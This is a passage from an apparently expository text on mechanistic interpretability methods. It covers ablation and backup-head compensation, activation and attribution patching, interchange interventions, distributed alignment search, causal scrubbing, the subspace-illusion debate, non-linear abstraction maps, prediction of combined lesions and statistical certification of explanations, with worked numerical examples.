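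For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the ablated layer's direct contribution. It should fall by at least that much, since ablating a layer may also deprive later layers of information they need. In one example, after the team ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit, and ablating it leads a later attention layer to add an extra 1.0 and an MLP to subtract 0.3 instead of 0.8. The logit then falls by only 0.5, so the ablation makes the layer look a quarter as important as it is in the ordinary run.

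Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The compensation was usually partial, and they left open whether the later layer also replaced information that other layers would have used.

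*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) reports that Gong and colleagues found in nine models that dormant backup components distort importance scores when an ablation activates them. A researcher who sees no effect from an ablation should therefore record how the later layers responded, or remove the suspected backups too, before ruling the component out.

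### When patching and ablation disagree

Khemais also proves that an ablation can miss an important component even when no other part of the network compensates for its loss. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a total is positive and "no" when it is negative. Each of three components adds 1 to the total on input A and subtracts 0.5 on input B. The network also adds a constant 0.5, so the total is 3.5 for A and −1 for B. A researcher runs the network on B and either ablates components or patches in their values from A.

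| Intervention on input B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Patch any one component with its value from A | ½ | Yes |
| Zero-ablate any one component | −½ | No |
| Zero-ablate all three components | ½ | Yes |

Patching any single component flips the answer, but ablating a single component never does. Patching raises a component by 1½, from −½ to 1, whereas ablation raises it by only ½, from −½ to 0. In general, if a component's value is *α*(A) on one input and *α*(B) on the other, and *β* is its weight in the total, patching changes the total by *β*[*α*(A) − *α*(B)] and zero ablation changes it by −*β α*(B). Either change can be large while the other is small. A researcher who ran only the patches would conclude that each component controls the answer, while one who ran only the single ablations would conclude that none of them matters.

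The mismatch remains under mean ablation. The average over A and B is ¼, and using this average raises the total to −¼, so the answer is still "no".

Khemais found a milder case in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The network is given a list of keys and values, then a marker and a token, and must output the value for the right key. The marker shows which of two formats the token is in, the key itself or a coded version of it. Patching the first MLP with its output from the other format flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases. With the relevant directions removed from the MLP's weights, the network still got 57 per cent of answers right. The component mattered, since the network failed on the other 43 per cent, but the ablation makes it look less decisive than the patch does.

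In another of these networks, a larger ablation reversed the result of a smaller one. Removing one direction from a single attention head made the network treat plain keys as coded in 93 per cent of the test cases, while it still handled coded keys correctly. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network treated coded keys as plain in 98 per cent of cases and handled plain keys correctly. A researcher who ablated only the head would probably conclude that it helps the network recognise plain keys, while one who ablated both would conclude that the head and MLP together help it decode coded keys.

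## Replacing activations with those from another input

Ablation shows whether a behaviour suffers without a component, but the behaviour can suffer for many reasons. Activation patching tests what information the component carries, because a researcher can predict which answer the network should give afterwards. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, but replaces one component's output with its output from the first prompt. The answer "Paris" would be informative because few disturbances would produce it, while many could stop the model from answering "Rome".

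The researcher chooses another input that differs in a particular respect, whereas resample ablation draws one at random. Her choice limits what she can conclude. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in different cities, but they also differ in age, height and other ways. If patching a component's output changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the component could carry the landmark's identity or only its city. To find out which, she could patch in the same output while the model answers a question about the Colosseum's height. If the component carries the landmark's identity, the model should now give the Eiffel Tower's height.

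### Estimating patches from gradients

A large model has too many components to patch one at a time, so researchers often screen them with a shortcut called attribution patching. Let *M*(*a*) be a score computed from the model's output, such as a logit difference, when a component has activation *a*. If a patch would change *a* by δ, its true effect is

Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*).

Attribution patching estimates this as the gradient of *M* at *a*, multiplied by δ. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for every component. The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate from *a* to *a* + δ.

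Suppose *M*(*a*) = *a*², *a* = 1 and δ = 2. The score rises from 1 to 9, but its slope at 1 is 2, so the estimated rise is 4 instead of 8. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* holds the second derivatives of *M*. Here *H* is 2, so the extra term is 4 and the corrected estimate is exact. In a real network, smaller errors remain. The size of the extra term divided by the size of the first estimate also helps show when the first estimate is unreliable. A ratio near zero means the first estimate is probably sound, while a ratio near 1, as in this example, means the error may be as large as the estimate.

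Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. In the models they compared, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting neurons with the local value produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than leaving the estimates uncorrected. The network-wide correction, applied in five small steps, reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Because it takes extra computation, they suggest using the ratio to choose which components to correct. Even a perfect estimate only reproduces the result of the patch, which the researcher still has to interpret.

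### Matched swaps in a simpler model

A patch becomes a test of an explanation when the researcher writes the explanation down as a small causal model and makes the same swap in both. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and she thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. Her model is

*P* = *X* + *Y*, output = *P* + *Z*.

She takes 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source. In the model, she replaces the base's partial sum, 3, with the source's, 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself. She then runs the network on the base input and replaces the activations she believes hold the partial sum with their values from a run on the source input. If her explanation is right, the network should also output 12. Making the same swap in both the model and the network is called an interchange intervention.

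We can tell from this example that the network holds some partial sum, but not which one. Each source number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any sum of two numbers raises the answer by 6. If the differences between source and base were less regular, we could tell which sum the network holds.

| Quantity swapped into 1, 2, 3 | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 4, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
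| First + second | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| Second + third | 11 + 1 = 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| First + third | 10 + 2 = 12 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| All three | 15 | 16 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs on which the network and the model give the same output after matched swaps:

accuracy = (number of pairs with equal outputs) / (number of pairs tested).

It measures causal abstraction. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network if a fixed translation maps the network's states to the model's states, and changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the model.

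The researcher also has to find where the network stores the partial sum, which may lie along directions that combine many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for these directions by learning a rotation of the activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The rotation is trained so that swapping a chosen number of the rotated coordinates makes the network give the outputs that the simpler model predicts.

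Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this analysis to GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They tested seven simple models at each layer. In three, *P* held a single number, in another three it held the sum of two, and in the last it held the total. Up to layer 4, the models with a single number had high accuracy, so the numbers were still separate. In the next layers, the sum of the first two numbers did better than the sum of either other pair. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 can attend only to earlier positions, so when it processes the second number it can use the first but not the third. By layer 11, only the total remained.

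No partial sum was fully accurate at any layer. Pîslar and colleagues inferred that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, so they combined the simple models into one whose structure depends on the input. Even with the combined model, requiring higher accuracy left fewer inputs with any explanation.

The model in which *P* held the total had perfect accuracy at every layer, even the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. This can happen because, if the swapped directions carry all three source numbers, the network gives the source's answer whether or not it has already added them. High accuracy therefore shows that the swapped activations carry enough information to determine *P*, but the network may hold that information in another form.

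### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method published in 2022, replaces everything that is irrelevant according to a hypothesis and checks how much of the original performance remains. This differs from an interchange intervention, which changes something relevant according to the hypothesis and checks for a particular new answer.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network keeps the sum of the first two numbers in one place and the third number in another, and that nothing else matters. The researcher can run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace the activation in the first place with its value on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as 2, 1, 8. She can replace the activation in the second place with its value on any input whose third number is 3, such as 7, 4, 3, and every other activation with its value on any input. The network should still output 6. If the first place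 also carries the third number and later layers use it there, the 8 will interfere and the output will often be wrong.

She repeats this over many inputs and calculates

performance recovered = [*E*(scrubbed) − *E*(random)] / [*E*(network) − *E*(random)],

where *E* is the average error and *E*(random) is the error after shuffling the right answers among the inputs. If the network's error is 1, the random error is 5 and the scrubbed error is 1.4, the hypothesis recovers 3.6/4, or 90 per cent.

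A vague hypothesis can pass this test easily. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every activation matters, the researcher can't replace anything, so the network keeps 100 per cent of its performance without the hypothesis explaining any of it. A precise hypothesis can also pass when it is false. Scrubbing would not reveal that a network still stored the first two numbers separately instead of adding them, because 2 and 1 have the same sum as 1 and 2, and the network would still output 6 after the swap above.

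The score is also an average, so errors on individual inputs can cancel, as they did in the circuit score for indirect objects. Components can cancel too. Suppose the hypothesis leaves out two that normally offset each other. If the researcher takes both replacements from the same random input, they will still offset each other and the omission won't hurt the score. If she takes them from different inputs, the omission may hurt it a lot. Both experiments are reasonable, and causal scrubbing at least requires her to specify which one her hypothesis implies.

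### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction within a component introduces another problem. If *v* is a vector of length 1, patching along *v* changes the base activation *h*(base) to

*h*(base) + [*v*·*h*(source) − *v*·*h*(base)] *v*.

Patching along a direction *v* copies the source's value along *v* and leaves everything orthogonal to *v* unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

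Their smallest example is a network that takes a number *x*, forms the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always *x*, which comes from the third entry. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second entry is 0 for every input, though changing it would change the output.

Suppose we now patch along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from *x* = 1 into *x* = −1. The source state is (1, 0, 1) and the base state is (−1, 0, −1), so their values along *v* are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 times *v*, or (1, 1, 0), to the base state. This gives (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, as if the patch had replaced *x*.

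| Direction patched | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First entry | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third entry | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Patching either the first entry or the second alone has no effect. Patching along the diagonal direction changes both entries together, so the difference in the first entry between the two inputs also changes the second. This gives the second entry a value that no input could have produced, and the output changes in response.

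Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and seems to contribute little to the task. They used DAS to find two directions for the S-inhibition heads' position signal, one in the space of this MLP's hidden neurons and one in the residual stream just after the layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. In the results below, removing more than 100 per cent of the logit difference means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

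| What the team patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect anything later. These dimensions are the inert part in the third row. Patching one direction in the hidden activity removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its inert part was removed. The residual stream has no inert dimensions in this strict sense, so the comparable test there was to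 remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, which made little difference. The S-inhibition heads write to this residual-stream direction, which was also close to the one that most affects the name movers' attention.

Makelov and colleagues discuss another interpretation of the MLP result: the MLP might contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found even stronger directions of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

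### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed DAS, and they think these directions reflect how the network really represents information. In the toy network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes *x* to the output and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −*x*. One can therefore describe the network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two ways and cancels one of them.

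Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the inert part is a bad test, because it rejects the right answer. The third entry of the hidden state, (0, 0, 1), is plainly the one that carries *x*. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first vector can't affect the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. They calculate that a patch using only the second vector keeps 20 per cent of the effect. In the example above, the output would move from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1.

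This figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the whole line that the vector spans, which means scaling it to length 1 first, and this patch moves the output to 1. But with this scaling, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the test, because its active part lies on the same line. The toy network outputs a single number, so only one line in the hidden space can affect it. The arithmetic therefore supports a weaker objection, that the test can't distinguish the right direction from the illusory one in this network. In GPT-2 small, up to 768 dimensions of the MLP can affect later layers, and the test gave different results for the two directions.

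The second dispute is about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main contrast, with interchange-intervention accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP, but took the 4 per cent as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can shrink by half without changing the model's behaviour, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

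One of Wu and colleagues' own results supports that argument. They searched each attention head in layer 8 separately for the name-order signal and got an accuracy of 0 per cent for every one, including the two S-inhibition heads. Searching those two together gave less than 20 per cent. They concluded that the signal is spread over several heads, rather than absent from these heads. Low accuracy for a single component is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

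Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of another experiment. Makelov and colleagues had found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that changed the facts it stated, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. They had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as in the indirect-object experiment.

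Both sides accept that these directions exist and are probably common. They disagree about whether a direction that works only through a normally inactive route belongs in an explanation of the network. In the toy network the question has no firm answer, because a rotation of the hidden space lets the diagonal direction and the third entry exchange roles. Makelov and colleagues concede this and base their argument on treating MLPs and attention heads as separate units in real models. Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) agree with them, arguing that the patch changes the answer through a previously unused route, so its success does not identify the natural mechanism. That view seems better for anyone who wants to know what the network does without intervention, though the direction could still be useful for controlling it.

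### Maps that can fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network, provided that five conditions hold:

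- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally test, which use values that some input could produce. Roughly, if each input produces a different activation, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the activation and compute every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the reverse map can return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

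The first experiments used a small network that receives four vectors and has to decide whether the first pair match if and only if the second pair do. One algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the results. With a rotation, the accuracy of this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the two results are available early and harder to separate later. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so it could no longer be used to tell where the network kept the results. With the most complex map, accuracy was more than 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

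Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on identifying indirect objects. Their algorithm first determines whether the names follow the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then picks the name to output. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the non-linear map could align the algorithm with them too. It also reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't guarantee these results. The accuracy was measured on held-out test examples, so simple memorisation of the training examples can't explain it.

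Some algorithms did not fit in practice. In the task with four vectors, an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because the information seemed to be present. A proof that a perfect map exists does not guarantee that it can be learned from limited data.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose with the model's performance. An eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout, including before training. The linear result is therefore much better evidence that the model learned something like the algorithm. But growing evidence suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could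 miss.

Researchers working on probes faced a similar choice between simple classifiers, which might miss information in the network, and powerful ones, which might supply it themselves. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that work, including controls for how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and favouring probes that give a short description of the data. None of these settled the probe debate, and the team doesn't claim that they would settle this one. A researcher can at least report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map, and whether an untrained network does equally well.

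### What a successful patch supports

A successful patch shows that a certain change at a certain place in the network is enough to produce a certain result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this falls short of finding the mechanism, using the example of a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If replacing a layer's activations makes the model refuse, a researcher can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not yet that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new attempts to trick the model.

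Several accounts of a network may predict the same result for every patch a researcher has tried, which is again the problem of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Repeatedly looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list controls for some of the more predictable rival accounts. Two of them, edits of matched size and tests on other behaviours, are also used in ablation. Using naturally occurring replacement values reduces the risk of pushing the network into an unfamiliar state. When a researcher edits the features of a sparse autoencoder, replacing an activation *x* with the edited reconstruction also deletes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. She can avoid this by adding only the change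 in the reconstruction to *x*. None of these controls would have exposed the diagonal direction in the toy network, where the source value came from an ordinary input. To expose it, she would have to test the route itself, by patching the first and second entries separately or by checking whether the second entry is ever nonzero.

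## Predicting interventions that were not used to build the explanation

A researcher can nearly always adjust an explanation to fit the interventions she has already run. If a patch has an unexpected result, she can add a backup head to the circuit or redraw the boundary between two groups. It is harder to predict the result of a held-out intervention, one she did not use to form or tune the explanation. How much harder depends on how that intervention differs from the earlier ones.

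### New inputs, new interventions and new combinations

Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head on 100 sentences and finds that the logit difference falls by 1 on average. The least demanding test is to repeat the same ablation on new sentences. If she has overfitted, the effect will be smaller. This is likely if she chose the head because it had the largest effect of 144 heads, since the largest measured effect is usually partly due to chance. That is why Huang ranked the heads in GPT-2 small on one set of examples and measured their effects on another. Overfitting can also come from something irrelevant that all her sentences share, such as a template, and new sentences written from the same template would not reveal it.

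A harder test uses new interventions on known components. She might double the head's output, or replace it with the output from a sentence about other people. An overfitted account works only for the kind of intervention she used to build it. In Khemais's network with three components, for example, anyone who had seen only the single ablations would wrongly expect single patches to do nothing. Similarly, she can't predict the effect of doubling the head's output just from knowing that ablating it causes a loss of 1 logit, but she can if she knows the head's role. If the head copies the name it attends to, doubling its output should raise that name's logit, and moving its attention to another name should raise the other name's logit instead.

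The third kind of test combines interventions on parts that she has so far treated separately. An overfitted account can fail this test because it treats the parts as independent when they are not. In the box with a battery *p*, two wires *a* and *b* to the bell, and a wire *c* to the lamp, removing *p* silences the bell, and removing any other single part leaves it ringing. The simplest rule that fits these results is additive: the damage from removing several parts is the sum of the damage from removing each one. The correct account is that the bell rings if and only if the box has *p* and at least one of *a* and *b*. If she removes both *a* and *b*, the additive rule predicts that the bell will still ring, while the correct account predicts that it will be silent.

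| Parts removed | Additive rule | Correct account |
|---|---|---|
| *p* and *a* | Silent | Silent |
| *p* and *b* | Silent | Silent |
| *p* and *c* | Silent | Silent |
| *a* and *b* | Rings | Silent |
| *a* and *c* | Rings | Rings |
| *b* and *c* | Rings | Rings |

The additive rule correctly predicts every individual removal and five of the six pairs. A researcher who tests one random pair has only a one-in-six chance of discovering that the rule is wrong. Similarly, the indirect-object circuit did well in the completeness test on random sets of heads but badly on the sets that Wang and colleagues had searched for.

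### Early work on predicting lesions

Some neuroscientists set out to predict the effects of combined lesions long before anyone ablated attention heads. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000) presented an algorithm that uses the loss of performance after a small set of lesions to identify the neurons or areas involved in a task and to predict performance after lesions to several elements at once. They tested it on two recurrent neural network models with complex interactions among the elements. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) developed this approach into functional contribution analysis. They concluded that analyzing even simple neuronal systems requires combined lesions, and questioned whether neuroscience's traditional single-lesion analysis was adequate.

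The next version used the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that Fakhar and Hilgetag later applied to their Space Invaders network. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used it to measure each element's contribution and the interactions between elements. They applied it to a model of a biological neural system and to data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of real brains. A companion study, *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004), used lesions and temporary deactivation to investigate how cats direct their attention in space.

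We can calculate the Shapley values for the bell by hand by adding the four parts to an empty box one at a time and crediting whichever part makes the bell start working. Over all possible orders, the battery gets the credit two thirds of the time, wires *a* and *b* one sixth of the time each, and *c* never. The analysis therefore finds the two wires that single removals missed. But it gives the battery four times the credit of either wire, and we cannot tell from the ⅔ that the part is a battery. The values are also averages over many combinations, so they do not by themselves show that removing both wires silences the bell. For that, we need a measure of interaction between pairs.

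### Pairs that interact

The simplest such measure compares the damage from a pair of lesions with the sum of the separate damages:

*J*(*i*, *j*) = *C*(*i* and *j*) − *C*(*i*) − *C*(*j*),

where *C* is the damage. If losing a behaviour completely counts as 1, the two bell wires have *J* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For the lamp, the battery and wire *c* have *J* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing either one already puts the lamp out. A positive value indicates that the parts can stand in for each other, and a negative value that each is useless without the other. When *J* is zero, the additive rule is right.

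Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, used this measure on an artificial network with 24 components whose roles he had fixed in advance. Of the 276 possible pairs of components, three were redundant and three were complementary. For each of 20 versions of the network, he measured the damage from lesioning each component alone, from lesioning 56 of the pairs, and from eight substitutions of one component for another. He trained predictors on these results and tested them on pairs he had not yet lesioned. The test set always contained at least one redundant and one complementary pair. He also scored these two kinds of pair separately as a harder test. The table gives the average error in the predicted damage, relative to the normal variation in the network's output.

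| Predictor | All held-out pairs | Challenge pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the single lesions | 0.0039 | 0.0538 |
| Learned from single lesions only | 0.0410 | 0.0208 |
| Learned from single lesions and pairs | 0.0268 | 0.0278 |

The additive rule was by far the best on the whole set, where most pairs barely interacted, but did much worse than the others on the challenge pairs. An account can therefore score best on average over ordinary combinations and still be wrong about the cases where the parts work together.

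The middle row shows that the challenge score can be misleading too. This predictor had the lowest error on the pairs that interact, although its training data included no pairs of lesions and therefore no evidence about interactions. A predictor could achieve this by predicting moderate damage for every pair. The sign of *J* is a more informative test. The predictor trained on pairs got the sign right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18 per cent of complementary pairs.

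Two further experiments, each on 30 new versions of the network, tested whether the predictor was learning from the pairs. When Tomaszewski gave it 56 pairs to learn from instead of 4, its average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When he kept the same 56 results but shuffled them among the pairs, the error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740. The shuffled data had the same spread of damage, so the predictor's success depended on each result being matched to the pair that caused it.

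He then used the predictions to choose interventions. In each trial, the program had to pick which of six pairs to switch off with the least damage. On a scale from 0 (the best available choice) to 1 (the worst), the learned predictor averaged 0.012 in trials that depended on redundancy, and the additive rule averaged 0.329. In ordinary trials, the additive rule did better, averaging 0.006 against 0.211 for the learned predictor. Both did badly with complementary pairs. Overall, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

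Tomaszewski describes this as a network acquiring predictive knowledge of itself, though he does not claim that it is self-aware. In the last two sets of experiments, the predictor was a collection of decision trees separate from the network. It learned how much damage to expect from lesioning components with certain measurable properties, but it does not describe what any component computes. The results are still good evidence that predictions can extend to untried combinations, partly because the program had to store every prediction and commit to every choice before it ran any of the held-out lesions.

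### Certifying an average

A handful of successful predictions may be luck, and a researcher who watches the results come in can stop at a favourable moment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with both problems by treating the tests as a sample from a population. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions her claim covers, and how often each should occur. She gives each test a score *Y* between 0 and 1, and the quantity she wants to know is

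θ = average of *Y* over the stated inputs and interventions.

To test a simplified model of a network, a researcher can set *Y* to 1 when the model and the network disagree after matched swaps and 0 when they agree. Then 1 − θ is the interchange-intervention accuracy. To test a patch, she can set *Y* to the share of the original logit difference that the patch restores, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

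If she decides on the number of tests *n* in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits her error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average she observes is within

√[ln(2/δ) / 2*n*]

of θ. For 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.05, she needs 738 tests. The guarantee fails if she checks the average after every test and stops when she likes it, because each check is another chance to be misled.

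Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test and guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that all the intervals contain θ. The researcher can check the interval after each test and stop whenever she likes. One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5 per cent risk among all possible values of *n*, but this makes the intervals wider. After 738 tests, the margin is about 0.11 instead of 0.05.

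A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For every possible value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets that the true average differs from that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that he ever reaches 20 coins is at most 5 per cent. The researcher rules out every value for which the gambler reaches 20 coins. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, and in Asiaee's experiments this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

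The first experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee used several methods to simplify one of its layers from 512 units to as few as 32. Each test replaced activations in both networks with those from a second image, choosing each remaining unit for replacement with probability *s*. One simplified version kept the 256 units whose activity varied most. When *s* was 0.1, it agreed with the original in 99.0 per cent of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90 per cent agreement. When *s* was 0.5, the same version agreed in only 68.9 per cent of tests, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90 per cent. Readers therefore need to know *s* to interpret a reported level of agreement.

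The additive rule for the bell behaves in the same way. Its accuracy is 100 per cent over single removals, 83 per cent over pairs picked at random, and zero if the population contains only the pair *a* and *b*. With enough tests, a researcher could obtain a valid certificate for each figure.

Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, by copying the heads' activations from an intact sentence into an altered one. All the circuits restored 96 or 97 per cent of the logit difference. Certifying that a circuit restored at least 90 per cent took 110 tests for the three name movers and 102 for the full set of 13 heads. The statistics are sound, but they do little to distinguish a three-head explanation from a much fuller one. The name movers copy the right name to the output, so restoring their activations restores the finished answer. The test therefore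 gives no reason to include the heads that work out which name is right. The score also treats any recovery above 100 per cent as perfect, even if the patch makes the model much more confident than it was on the intact sentence.

A researcher may want to test mainly interventions that look likely to fail. Asiaee allows this by weighting the results: if she tries an intervention twice as often as the stated population would, each result counts half as much. Some tests must still come from the original population, so that no weight becomes too large. The weighting keeps the estimate of θ unbiased, but targeting likely failures did not reduce the number of tests needed in a comparison with five runs per method. Ordinary random sampling had the lowest median number of tests, both for certifying a good simplification and for exposing a bad one. The method that learned from earlier failures came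 close in the second case, with a median of 118 tests against 88.

The guarantee covers only the average over the stated population. A rare failure lowers that average only slightly, so an explanation can score highly and still be wrong about the pairs that matter most. Asiaee describes this limit as the difference between estimation and identification. The method reliably estimates a score from a finite number of tests, but it can't establish that the score captures the network's causal structure.

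### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A correct account of a mechanism should also help predict when the network will make mistakes. In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be right, including on kinds of input they had not used to develop the predictor. One of their methods intervened on the model to check whether it was using the expected internal variable. The other predicted from the value of that variable. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

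This is encouraging evidence that mechanisms carry over to new inputs better than correlations do. But the test uses new inputs, and the predictor only has to predict whether an answer is correct. It can do well by detecting when one important variable is missing, even if the rest of the explanation is wrong.

### Predictions that cannot fail

Some predictions succeed because of how the researcher calculates them. McCann (2026) gives a frank example in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. He trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to read strings of three kinds of bracket and report each bracket's type and nesting depth, and whether the string was still valid. Before the analysis, he set numerical thresholds for an explanation to meet. One was a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of replacing each component's activation with its average.

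He first predicted these effects from gradients, using attribution patching, but the predictions failed badly. Across five trained networks, their correlation with the measured effects was negative in three and at most 0.585 in the others. He blamed the small, noisy gradients at the end of training, which are a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

He then switched to integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient at many points between the average activation and the real one. In the earlier example with the score *M*(*a*) = *a*², attribution patching predicted a rise of 4 instead of 8. If we split the change in *a* from 1 to 3 into two steps of length 1 and use the gradient in the middle of each, we get 3 + 5 = 8. With enough steps, this works for any smooth function, because adding up the gradient along a path gives the change in the function's value from start to end.

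With 32 steps, the correlation exceeded 0.9995 for every network. McCann points out that this result is a mathematical identity and not evidence for his explanation. The calculation uses only the network, so it would have worked equally well if he had assigned every head the wrong role. He had replaced a prediction that failed with one that could not fail. Calculating the gradient at 32 points also takes more work than running the one ablation it predicts.

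Another of his tests was circular for a different reason. It compared the weights in the explanation with the weights in the network, but the explanation was a tidied copy of the trained network with labels attached, so the difference was zero from the start. Only his test of behaviour was a real test for this network, and the explanation failed it, with an error 1.74 times the maximum he had allowed.

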